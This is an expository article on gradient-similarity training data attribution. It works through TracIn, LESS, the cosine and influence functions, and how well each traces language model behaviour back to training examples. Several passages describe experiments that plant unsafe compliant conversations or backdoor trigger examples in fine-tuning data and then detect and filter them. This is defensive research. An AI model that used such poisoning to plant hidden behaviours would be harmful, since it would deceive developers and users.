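# Gradient similarity as a way to trace language model behaviour to training examples, and its reliability at large scale

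## What it means for a training example to influence a model

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the model does. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) divides the task into three parts: the behaviour to explain, the pieces of training data that might account for it (usually single documents or conversations), and a measure of influence that links the two. Researchers use attribution to trace factual answers to their sources, to find poisoned data and to decide what to train on. Gradient similarity, which needs less computation than many other attribution methods, compares the change that a training example would make to a model's parameters with the change that would make the behaviour more likely.

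Suppose a developer further trains a general-purpose language model on about 40,000 conversations to make it a chat assistant. A user then asks the assistant for something dangerous, and it complies. The developer wants to know which conversations led it to comply. Reading all of them would take months, and a keyword search would miss any conversation that encourages compliance but shares no words with the harmful answer.

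In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) deliberately added unsafe examples to a training set. They started with 41,573 ordinary conversations and added 97 in which an assistant complies with an unsafe request and 127 in which it handles such a request safely. About one conversation in 430 was therefore unsafe. After training on this mixture, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 28 of 30 test prompts. It gave unsafe answers to 20 of the 30 after training on the ordinary conversations alone, so the added unsafe conversations account for only part of the behaviour.

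### Loss, gradients and the stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens in the training text more probable.

The loss measures how far the model still is from that goal. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. A token with probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. For a whole answer *r* to a prompt *p*, the losses of the tokens add up:

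loss(*r* | *p*) = − Σᵢ log P(*r*ᵢ | *p*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

A low loss on an answer means that the model is likely to give it. Pan and colleagues add up each token's loss. Other researchers divide this sum by the number of tokens, so that a document does not have a larger loss merely because it is long.

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Each number is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Together the numbers give the direction in parameter space (a space with one dimension per parameter) in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each example has its own gradient, so each moves the parameters in its own direction, and every method that compares gradients starts from these per-example gradients.

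Training usually comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge from a very large body of text. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of English web text, about 160 billion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set, such as the developer's 40,000 conversations. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536. The gradients used for attribution are smaller too, because they have one entry for each trained parameter. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. Attribution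 methods compute their gradients at one or more checkpoints, often just the last.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Say the developer deletes one conversation, trains the model again from the same starting point, and finds the harmful answer less likely than before. Then that conversation had influence on the answer. This procedure is leave-one-out retraining, and it supplies the usual definition:

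influence of example *k* on target *q* = (loss on *q* after training without *k*) − (loss on *q* after training on everything)

The target is the output, or set of outputs, whose origin the developer wants to find. A positive value means that removing the example made the model less likely to produce the target, and a negative value means that removing it made the model more likely to do so.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence as the expected difference in a behaviour between the actual model and a counterfactual one. They point out that this difference has a value only after someone chooses how to measure the behaviour, what to do to the example, and how to get from the altered data to a new model. Under leave-one-out, the developer removes the example and retrains. Gradient similarity corresponds to giving the example extra weight and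 taking a single training step from the finished model. Because these are different quantities, they can rank examples differently even without approximation error.

An example's measured influence can also depend on whether it is removed or added. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes influence in terms of adding a copy of an example to the dataset. Removing the example has roughly the opposite effect only when the change is very small. Li and colleagues compared removing examples with giving them extra weight, using a simple image classifier small enough for them to compute both effects accurately. The two resulting rankings of examples became less similar as the extra weight changed.

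Leave-one-out can also miss the influence of examples that repeat each other. If 97 conversations all contain the same lesson, deleting any one of them leaves 96 others. Each may then have an influence close to zero, although deleting them all would change the model a good deal. For that reason, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines the ideal measure of influence for a whole subset of the data, as the change in loss on the target when the subset is removed and the model is retrained by the same procedure.

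### Why nobody retrains for every example

Leave-one-out needs one training run for each example and one more with all the data. For the 41,797 conversations in the mixture that Pan and colleagues built, that means 41,798 runs. If each run took an hour, one machine would take nearly five years to finish them.

That figure is optimistic because training is noisy. The order of the examples and other random choices differ from run to run, and can easily affect the model more than one conversation does. Repeating everything with different random seeds and averaging the results reduces this noise, but with 50 seeds the five years become about 239.

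Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran the experiment on a small scale. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on 1,024 short stretches of text and measured the effect of removing 50 of them, one at a time, over 50 seeds. This took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 would have taken 51,250.

Measuring influence by retraining is infeasible for pretraining. Chang and colleagues would have needed 365 million pretraining runs, and they describe even one as expensive. Measuring the influence of groups of examples would also take too many runs, because the 41,797 conversations contain about 873 million pairs and far more sets of 97. Practical methods for large models therefore estimate influence from the gradients of one or a few training runs, and the accuracy of those estimates then has to be tested.

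### Three ways to check a score

Researchers check influence scores with detection, fidelity and filtering tests. Each test concerns a different property of the scores, so a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others, although people often read it that way.

Detection is the ability to rank the examples known to be responsible for a behaviour above the rest. Experimenters usually plant these examples so that they know which ones are responsible. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that the model could have learned them only from the training documents.

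The simplest measure of detection is recall, the share of all the examples that caused the behaviour that appear among the top-ranked examples. Precision is the share of those top-ranked examples that caused the behaviour. Yu and colleagues use Recall@N, which is recall within the N highest-ranked documents when N documents support a fact. Researchers who trace facts also use a looser recall@10, the proportion of facts with at least one supporting document in the top ten. They also use the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all facts of one divided by the rank of the first supporting document.

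Two further measures cover the whole ranking instead of a fixed cut-off. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example that caused the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, so random scores give 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the list, and random scores give roughly the share of examples in the data that caused the behaviour.

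ROC-AUC and AUPRC differ greatly when culprits are rare. If a ranking of the 41,797 conversations put 417 innocent ones first, then all 97 culprits, then everything else, its ROC-AUC would be 0.99. But a developer reading from the top would go through 417 conversations before reaching a culprit, and precision would never exceed 19%, so AUPRC would be low.

Fidelity is how closely the scores agree with the measured effects of retraining. The direct way to measure it is to rank a set of examples by score, rank them again by their leave-one-out effects (the effect of retraining the model without each one), and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

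Because removing single examples gives such noisy results and takes so much compute, most researchers rely on the linear datamodeling score (LDS). In the procedure *FrED* (2026) describes, researchers train a model on each of several random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict how the model trained on it will behave towards the target. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between these predictions and the models' actual behaviour. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each containing half the data, so it needs 100 training runs rather than tens of thousands.

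*RL-IF* (2026) used the LDS because the signal from single examples was too weak in reinforcement learning, but it notes that adding up scores assumes that the effects themselves add up. Examples that repeat each other break that assumption. The LDS has a less obvious problem for a developer looking for a few bad conversations. A random half of the data will nearly always contain about half of the 97 bad conversations, so the subsets hardly differ in how many they contain, and none comes close to showing how the model would behave without them.

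When even 100 runs are too many, Chang and colleagues use a substitute they call the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on an example that the method ranked highly, and record how much the probability of the target increases.

The filtering test comes closest to what the developer wants. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, and measures whether the behaviour has changed. For harmful answers, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the proportion of unsafe test prompts that get an unsafe response.

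Results from different filtering tests are hard to compare because the tests remove different numbers of examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removes 30, while Pan and colleagues remove 100. With a fixed number of passes through the data, removing examples also reduces the number of training steps, so some of any change comes from shorter training. The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained after removing the same number of examples, chosen at random or by another method.

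### When a method passes one test and fails another

The tests sometimes agree. Li and colleagues planted training examples that taught a model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared. The gradient-based ranking that best detected the planted examples also did well at filtering. Removing the 10% of examples it ranked highest and retraining cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

Chang and colleagues found that the search method that was better at finding sentences stating a fact was worse at finding sentences that influence the model. They gave their 8-billion-parameter model 5,415 facts to complete and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the ones behind each answer. BM25, an old search formula that counts matching words without using the model, put a sentence stating the fact in its top ten for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for TrackStar, their gradient-based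 method. But one more training step on a sentence chosen by BM25 raised the probability of the answer by an average of 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence chosen by TrackStar. Sentences annotated as stating the fact, the gold standard for detection, raised it by only 0.52 points.

This comparison probably favors TrackStar a little, because the tail-patch score measures the effect of one further training step, which is very nearly what gradient-based methods estimate. The score also starts from a finished model, which may have little left to learn from a plain statement of a fact it already knows. Retraining without those statements could give a different result, but at this scale it would take too much compute to check.

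Two methods can also detect unsafe examples equally well but differ in how much filtering with them improves the model. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues planted a different set of unsafe conversations and compared their gradient-based ranking with Llama-Guard, a classifier that judges whether text is unsafe without using the model being trained. Each method placed 57 unsafe conversations in its top 100, a recall of 86.4%. Pan and colleagues then removed each top 100 and retrained Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate was 50% after filtering with Llama-Guard, the same as with no filtering, and 5% after filtering with the gradient-based ranking. These rates are imprecise because they come from only 20 test prompts, with ten unsafe answers in one case and one in the other. Still, such a large gap between two methods with identical recall suggests that some unsafe conversations do far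 more damage than others, a difference that recall does not measure.

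## The gradient dot product and cosine as estimates of influence

The simplest way to compare the gradients of a training example and a target is the dot product, which multiplies their entries for each parameter and adds up the products. The dot product times the learning rate approximates how much one training step on the example would lower the loss on the target.

### The effect of one training step

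Let θ stand for the model's parameters, g(*z*) for the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, and g(*q*) for the gradient of the loss on the target *q*. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the loss on the target changes by about the dot product of its gradient with that movement:

loss(*q*) at θ + Δ ≈ loss(*q*) at θ + g(*q*) · Δ

In plain gradient descent, a step on *z* moves the parameters in the direction opposite to g(*z*), and the learning rate η sets how far:

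Δ = −η g(*z*)

Substituting this movement into the approximation gives

change in loss(*q*) ≈ −η g(*q*) · g(*z*)

A positive dot product means the step lowers the loss and makes the target more likely, while a negative one means the step makes the target less likely.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the target's gradient is (3, 1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and training example B has gradient (2, −2). The dot product with the target is 3×1 + 1×0 = 3 for A and 3×2 + 1×(−2) = 4 for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A would lower the loss on the target by about 0.3, and a step on B would lower it by about 0.4. B's change to the second parameter would raise the loss by about 0.2, but its change to the first would lower it by about 0.6.

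These figures are only accurate for small steps. The approximation treats the slope of the loss as constant, but it changes as the parameters move. The error grows roughly with the square of the step's length, so halving the learning rate halves the estimated change but cuts the error to about a quarter. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked the approximation on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss on 100 test images at individual training steps. That network had 240,000 parameters, and Llama-3-8B has about 33,000 times as many.

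### Adding up the steps of a training run

A model usually sees each training example more than once, so an example's influence has to be added up over several steps. Pruthi and colleagues define the ideal influence of *z* on *q* as the total fall in the loss on *q* over all the steps that used *z*. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all the examples on *q* add up exactly to the fall in the loss on *q* over the whole run. But measuring those falls directly would require knowing *q* before training began.

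Replacing each fall in loss with its gradient estimate removes that requirement. The result is TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence":

TracIn(*z*, *q*) = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(*z*) · gₜ(*q*), over every step *t* that used *z*

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that training on one example at a time would be far too slow, so developers average the gradients of a batch of examples at each step. Pruthi and colleagues account for batching by dividing each dot product by the batch size, which scales every example's score equally and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

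TracIn still needs the parameters at every step, and nobody stores all of those for a large model. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only the saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(*z*, *q*) = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(*z*) · gᵢ(*q*), over checkpoints *i* = 1, …, *k*

This assumes that the model trains on each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, and that the learning rate stays constant over that interval. It also assumes that the gradient at a checkpoint is close to the gradient at the earlier step when the model trained on the example.

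The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step version of TracIn than the last checkpoint did. By the end of training, the loss has flattened and most gradients are tiny. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and warn that the final model alone may give noisy scores. In an experiment with photographs, they ranked examples by score to find mislabelled ones. Scores from an early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned to recognise different classes at different times.

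Even when it uses every training step, TracIn estimates something different from leave-one-out retraining. When many conversations repeat the same lesson, leave-one-out can fail to detect the influence of any of them, but TracIn can give each one a positive score because each lowered the loss when the model trained on it. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it is one for finding the examples that contributed to a behaviour. It is a disadvantage for predicting the effect of deletion, because TracIn scores add across examples, whereas the effects of deleting those examples do not.

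TracIn also leaves out the indirect effects of a step. A step on *z* changes the parameters, which changes the gradients of all later examples and so every later step. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, write out the full effect of giving an example less weight and show that TracIn drops the term for these later changes. Calculating that term requires the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradients change as the parameters move.

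### Comparing directions with the cosine

The dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as on the angle between them. A gradient's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine, which depends only on the angle:

cos(g(*q*), g(*z*)) = g(*q*) · g(*z*) / (‖g(*q*)‖ ‖g(*z*)‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-parameter example, the gradient norms are about 3.16 for the target, 1 for A and 2.83 for B. The cosine with the target is 3 / (3.16 × 1) ≈ 0.95 for A and 4 / (3.16 × 2.83) ≈ 0.45 for B. A therefore ranks first by cosine, although B has the larger dot product (4, compared with 3 for A).

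Both rankings are valid. A plain gradient-descent step on B would lower the target's loss more than a step on A, but mainly because the step is longer. For each unit of distance the parameters move, the loss falls by about 3 with A and about 1.4 with B. The cosine compares the examples as though every step had the same length.

At a single checkpoint, the norm of the target's gradient doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every training example. With several checkpoints it does, because the dot product gives more weight to checkpoints where that norm is larger, while the cosine version weights checkpoints only by the learning rate.

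### Why long gradients can be misleading

Examples that the model predicts badly tend to have long gradients. Some of these examples contain something important that the model has not learned yet, but others are rare, garbled or mislabelled. Because the dot product grows with gradient length, the same few examples can rank near the top for many unrelated targets.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia articles into categories such as politicians and artists. Articles that the classifier got wrong had large gradients and appeared among the strongest influences, positive or negative, on many different targets. They removed those articles from the results to see a clearer pattern. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports a similar effect with handwritten digits, some of them deliberately mislabelled. For an image of a 5, the highest-scoring examples with unnormalised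 gradients sometimes included digits mislabelled as 5s. When every gradient was scaled to the same length, the top three were real 5s in a similar style.

Large gradients also explain some of the best-known evidence for TracIn. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of a set of 50,000 photographs and ranked every example by its influence on itself. More than 80% of the mislabelled examples appeared in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two earlier methods. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared norm, so the experiment shows that mislabelled examples have large gradients. This is useful for cleaning data, but it does not test whether the dot product can link a training example to a different output.

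*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) includes a control that ranks examples by the norms of their gradients, without using any target. If this control finds the responsible examples about as well as the method being tested, the method is mostly detecting large gradients. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), which studies music generation models, examines gradient size and alignment separately as possible reasons for a high score. For training examples that influence many outputs, it compares the scores first with the norms of the examples' gradients, then with how well those gradients align with the average direction of the outputs' gradients.

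The cosine removes this bias but also discards real differences in the size of the effect. Suppose a third training example, C, has the gradient (0.003, 0.001). This gradient points in the same direction as the target's, so its cosine is 1 and C ranks above both A and B. But its dot product is 0.01, and a step on C with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the target's loss by about 0.001, compared with 0.3 for A. The model may have already learned C thoroughly, in which case more training on it would have almost no effect.

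*CompassPlay* (2026) compares the two measures as training signals for a model that proposes problems for another model to solve. The dot product gave better results on unfamiliar kinds of problem for much of the run, but the cosine overtook it around step 160. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine was ahead by 2.3 percentage points on familiar problems and 3.0 on unfamiliar ones. The comparison used only one random seed, so it is weak evidence for either measure.

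### How LESS adapts the score to instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to choose the 5% of about 270,000 such examples that are most useful for a particular skill. It changes the training gradient, the target and the way gradients are compared.

They changed the training gradient because developers rarely fine-tune language models with plain gradient descent. Most use Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. At each step, Adam moves the parameters in the direction opposite to

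Γ(*z*) = *m* / √(*v* + ε)

where *m* and *v* are the two averages after including the gradient of *z*, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters whose gradients are usually large therefore move less than they would in plain gradient descent. Xia and colleagues replace g(*z*) with Γ(*z*) but leave the target's gradient as it is, because only the training example produces a step.

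This adjustment can change the scores considerably. Suppose gradients for the second parameter in the earlier example have usually been four times as large as those for the first. If we ignore Adam's averaging of past gradients, Adam shrinks the second entry to a quarter of its size relative to the first. B's gradient changes from (2, −2) to (2, −0.5), and its cosine with the target rises from 0.45 to 0.84, while A's stays at 0.95.

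Adam's running averages exist only while a model is training, and they depend on the data that it has already seen. LESS therefore begins with a short warm-up, in which the model trains on a random 5% of the data for four passes. It uses LoRA, and saves a checkpoint after each pass. The score is

LESS(*z*, *q*) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(gᵢ(*q*), Γᵢ(*z*))

where ηᵢ is the average learning rate during pass *i*. Using the average stops an example from scoring higher merely because it came up early in a pass, when the learning rate was higher. To save storage, Xia and colleagues also shorten the gradients by random projection before comparing them.

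The target is a small set of examples of the desired skill. It contains five questions per subject for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; one question per language for TydiQA, which asks about passages in nine languages; and three examples per task for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Xia and colleagues average the gradients within each subject, language or task, score each training example against every average, and keep its highest score. An example that helps with only one subject can therefore still rank near the top.

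They chose the cosine because the dot product favours short responses. They average the loss over the tokens in a response, and the norm of the gradient falls as the response gets longer. The table shows how Llama-2-7B performed after training on 5% of the data, chosen at random, by dot product or by cosine. The average length of the chosen data, in tokens, is in parentheses.

| Test | Random | Dot product | Cosine |
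|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

On TydiQA and BBH, choosing data by dot product was worse than choosing it at random. Averaged over the three tests, choosing by cosine scored 3.6 points higher than choosing by dot product. The adjustment for Adam made less difference. In a separate comparison with a longer warm-up, the adjustment raised the average from 49.7 to 50.5 but slightly lowered the result on TydiQA. The gain is small for such a large change to the formula, although *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) treats a mismatched optimiser as the main error that comes from how these scores are set up. Using four checkpoints instead of one raised the average from 47.8 to 49.3.

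The direction of the length bias may depend on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens. If the gradients of individual tokens were independent noise, a response four times as long would have an average gradient with half the norm and a summed gradient with twice the norm. This could help explain why *OptiSelect* (2026) describes work that found a bias towards long examples rather than short ones. The cosine is the same for both losses, because their gradients differ only in norm.

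LESS is good evidence that gradient similarity carries useful information about training data, but the results vary with the setting. For Llama-2-7B, training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected beat training on the full dataset on TydiQA, but not on MMLU or BBH. When *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compared ways of representing examples, LESS gradients were clearly the best for three of five target tasks. With a different pool of training data, methods that compare examples without gradients did as well or better. Pan and colleagues used the main features of LESS, including the cosine, the Adam adjustment and the small target set, to search for unsafe conversations.

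### Tokens with large gradients

The cosine puts all examples on the same scale, but it doesn't correct for differences in gradient size between the tokens within an example. A few tokens with large gradients can still determine the direction of the whole gradient. Suppose A gains one badly predicted token with the gradient (−3, 9). This is at right angles to the target's gradient, so A's dot product remains 3. But its total gradient becomes (−2, 9), and its cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

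Liu and Yang argue that influence methods overestimate tokens with large gradient norms. They prove that the upper limit on the error in an estimated parameter change grows with the norm. They also retrained a simple digit classifier without each of 100 training images and found that the error grew in proportion to the norm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an estimate that is always wrong by the same percentage would show the same pattern, with larger errors for examples with larger effects.

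Their test on individual tokens is more direct. They took ten tokens from each of ten training examples and retrained a language model with about half a billion parameters without each token in turn. Some tokens with large gradients had little or no effect on the parameters. The test covered only 100 tokens, so it shows that such tokens exist but not how common they are. It also measured changes in the parameters rather than in the loss on a target.

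Their remedy is to scale every token's gradient to length 1 before adding the gradients together, and then to scale the total to length 1 as well:

score(*z*, *q*) = g(*q*) · *u* / ‖*u*‖, where *u* = Σⱼ gⱼ(*z*) / ‖gⱼ(*z*)‖

Here gⱼ(*z*) is the gradient of token *j*. In the altered version of A, this brings the cosine back up from 0.10 to 0.81, because the badly predicted token now has no more weight than the useful one.

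To test the method, Liu and Yang invented people with birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses, and trained models on their biographies. When a model gave a correct personal detail, a method succeeded if it ranked that person's biography first. With a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters, the dot product succeeded for 5.6% of the details, the cosine for 12.2% and the adjusted score for 95.6%. With a Qwen1.5 model of 1.8 billion parameters, the figures were 1.5%, 2.8% and 78.8%. Adding checkpoints helped little. On two smaller GPT-2 models, TracInCP with three checkpoints had the same accuracy as the dot product at a single checkpoint. On a third, TracInCP succeeded for 10.1% of the details and the dot product for none.

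These improvements are very large, but the task suits the method. The model's answers repeat text from the biographies, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that a text search would also do well. They therefore built a second dataset in which the model had to work out the answer, for example by converting a festival in the biography into a date. On that dataset, the adjusted score's accuracy fell to 50.0% for the GPT-2 model and 13.3% for the Qwen1.5 model. The best earlier method they could run on the Qwen1.5 model reached 10.0%.

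The second dataset's answer key is also flawed. Liu and Yang checked a subset of the data by removing each biography and retraining the model. Removing the expected biography had the largest effect for every correct answer in the first dataset, but for only 13.3% of correct answers in the second. Low accuracy on the second dataset may therefore partly reflect real influence from other biographies. The adjustment also has the same drawback as the cosine, but for each token. A comma can count as much as a phone number, even if the phone number has a much larger effect on the model.

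### What positive, negative and near-zero scores mean

A positive dot product at one checkpoint means that a small enough gradient-descent step on the training example would make the target more likely. A positive cosine of the same gradients means the same thing, because dividing by the norms does not change the sign. For LESS, the step is an Adam step. When scores are summed over several checkpoints, the total can be positive even if the step would have made the target less likely at some of them.

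A positive score does not establish that the model learned the behaviour from the example. Pruthi and colleagues note that a developer can also calculate the score for text that was never in the training data, in which case it estimates what training on that text would have done. A positive score also does not mean that deleting the example would change the behaviour.

The sign of the score can also fail to separate useful examples from the rest. When Xia and colleagues used MMLU questions as the target, none of their training examples had a negative score, so only the ranking was informative.

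It is also unclear how much a high score reflects shared content. Xia and colleagues describe a target question in Bengali about a passage of text. A word-matching search returned an unrelated Bengali exercise, while LESS returned an English question about a passage. They take this as a sign that LESS finds examples requiring similar reasoning. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) argues that gradient similarity depends largely on the format of the answer rather than the content of the task, and that LESS mostly selects examples in the same format as the target. The Bengali example fits both explanations, since the target and the question LESS returned both ask for a year. When a developer traces a harmful answer, a training conversation could therefore score highly just because its format is similar.

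A negative score means that a step on the example would make the target less likely. Sometimes the reason is clear. In the experiment on Wikipedia articles, the target was an article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish politician who was also a writer. The articles with the most negative scores included two about people labelled as artists who were also politicians. Training on those would encourage the classifier to label someone like Azaña as an artist. But Xia and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the lowest-scoring examples for TydiQA and BBH. A negative score therefore does not show that a conversation is a safe demonstration, or that removing it would make harmful answers more common.

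Near-zero scores are the hardest to interpret. The two gradients may be at right angles, so that a step on the example has almost no immediate effect on the target. But a dot product is also close to zero when the example's gradient is very short, which can happen because the model has already learned the example. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. At a probability of 0.99, this factor is only 0.01. A document that taught the model a fact can therefore have a dot product near zero. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem with influence functions, which can rank confidently predicted examples as having no influence.

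Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. An example with a dot product of 3 at an early checkpoint and −3 at a later one has a total of zero if the learning rate is the same at both, even though it affected the target each time. A developer can distinguish these cases from the gradient norms and the score at each checkpoint, but not from the total alone.

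## The curvature correction that plain gradient similarity leaves out

The dot product accounts for only one training step on an example, and later steps on other examples can undo or reinforce its effect. An influence function uses the same two gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the final effect that leave-one-out retraining would measure. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how single data points affect a fitted model, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

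### From one step to the end of training

Suppose training has reached the parameters that minimise the average loss over *n* examples. The average gradient there is zero, because the gradients of the individual examples cancel out. If *z* now gets a small extra weight ε, they no longer cancel, and further training moves the parameters by some amount Δ until they do. Moving by Δ changes the average gradient by about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian of the average loss. The parameters therefore settle where

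*H*Δ + ε g(*z*) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε *H*⁻¹ g(*z*)

As before, the loss on the target changes by about g(*q*) · Δ. Removing *z* is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/*n*, so

(loss on *q* without *z*) − (loss on *q* with *z*) ≈ (1/*n*) g(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ g(*z*)

The factor 1/*n* is the same for every example and doesn't affect the ranking. The influence score is therefore

influence(*z*, *q*) = g(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ g(*z*)

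Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example. Without *H*⁻¹, the formula is the plain dot product of the gradients.

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Multiplying a gradient by *H*⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector by the curvature there. This shrinks the components in directions of high curvature and enlarges those in flat ones.

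In the two-parameter example, suppose the average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. The target's gradient is (3, 1), A's is (1, 0) and B's is (2, −2), so the scores are:

- A: (3×1)/4 + (1×0)/0.5 = 0.75
- B: (3×2)/4 + (1×(−2))/0.5 = 1.5 − 4 = −2.5

B had the larger dot product, but its influence is negative. A single step on B helps the target because it moves the first parameter in a useful direction. But the loss on the other examples rises steeply as that parameter moves, so later steps undo most of the movement. The other examples barely constrain the second parameter, so B can move it a long way, and that movement makes the target less likely.

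Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. They show its effect with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without *H*⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. With *H*⁻¹, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

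### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change to the data is small. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions.

Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computing time or to avoid overfitting. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downwards in some directions. If the second parameter in the example had a curvature of −0.5, B's score would be 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 instead of −2.5. That score would be meaningless because the loss would have no minimum along that parameter.

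The Hessian has no inverse if the loss is completely flat in some direction. This is common in large networks, where many parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Curvature close to zero is also a problem. With a curvature of 0.001 along the second parameter, B's score would be about −2,000, nearly all of it from a direction that the data hardly constrains.

The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight. Removing one of 41,797 conversations is a small change, but removing all 97 harmful ones may not be. Influence scores, like TracIn scores, add up across examples, even though the effect of removing several examples together is not the sum of the effects of removing each one.

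Koh and Liang found that the formula can still work when some of these conditions fail. They trained a small image network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 training images with the largest scores, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But they measured the actual changes by continuing to train the finished network without each image, rather than retraining it from scratch.

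### Gauss-Newton and damping

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, *G*, avoids negative curvature. The Hessian is the sum of two terms, one from the curvature of the loss as the model's outputs change and the other from the curvature of the outputs as the parameters change. *G* keeps only the first term, as if the outputs were a linear function of the parameters. For the usual language model loss, that term has no negative curvature.

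For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, output θ² and loss ½(θ² − 4)². At θ = 1, the curvature of the loss is 4 − 6 = −2. The 4 is the Gauss-Newton term, and the −6 comes from the curvature of the output. At θ = 2, the model fits perfectly, so the output term is zero and the Gauss-Newton term equals the full curvature, 16. The Gauss-Newton approximation is therefore best when the model fits its training data closely. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, warn that the discarded term may contain information useful for attribution, even though dropping it makes the calculation more stable.

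*G* can still have curvatures of zero. Damping solves this by adding a positive constant λ to every curvature, so the score becomes

g(*q*) · (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ g(*z*)

where *I* is the identity matrix. The size of λ can decide the ranking, as the two-parameter example shows:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

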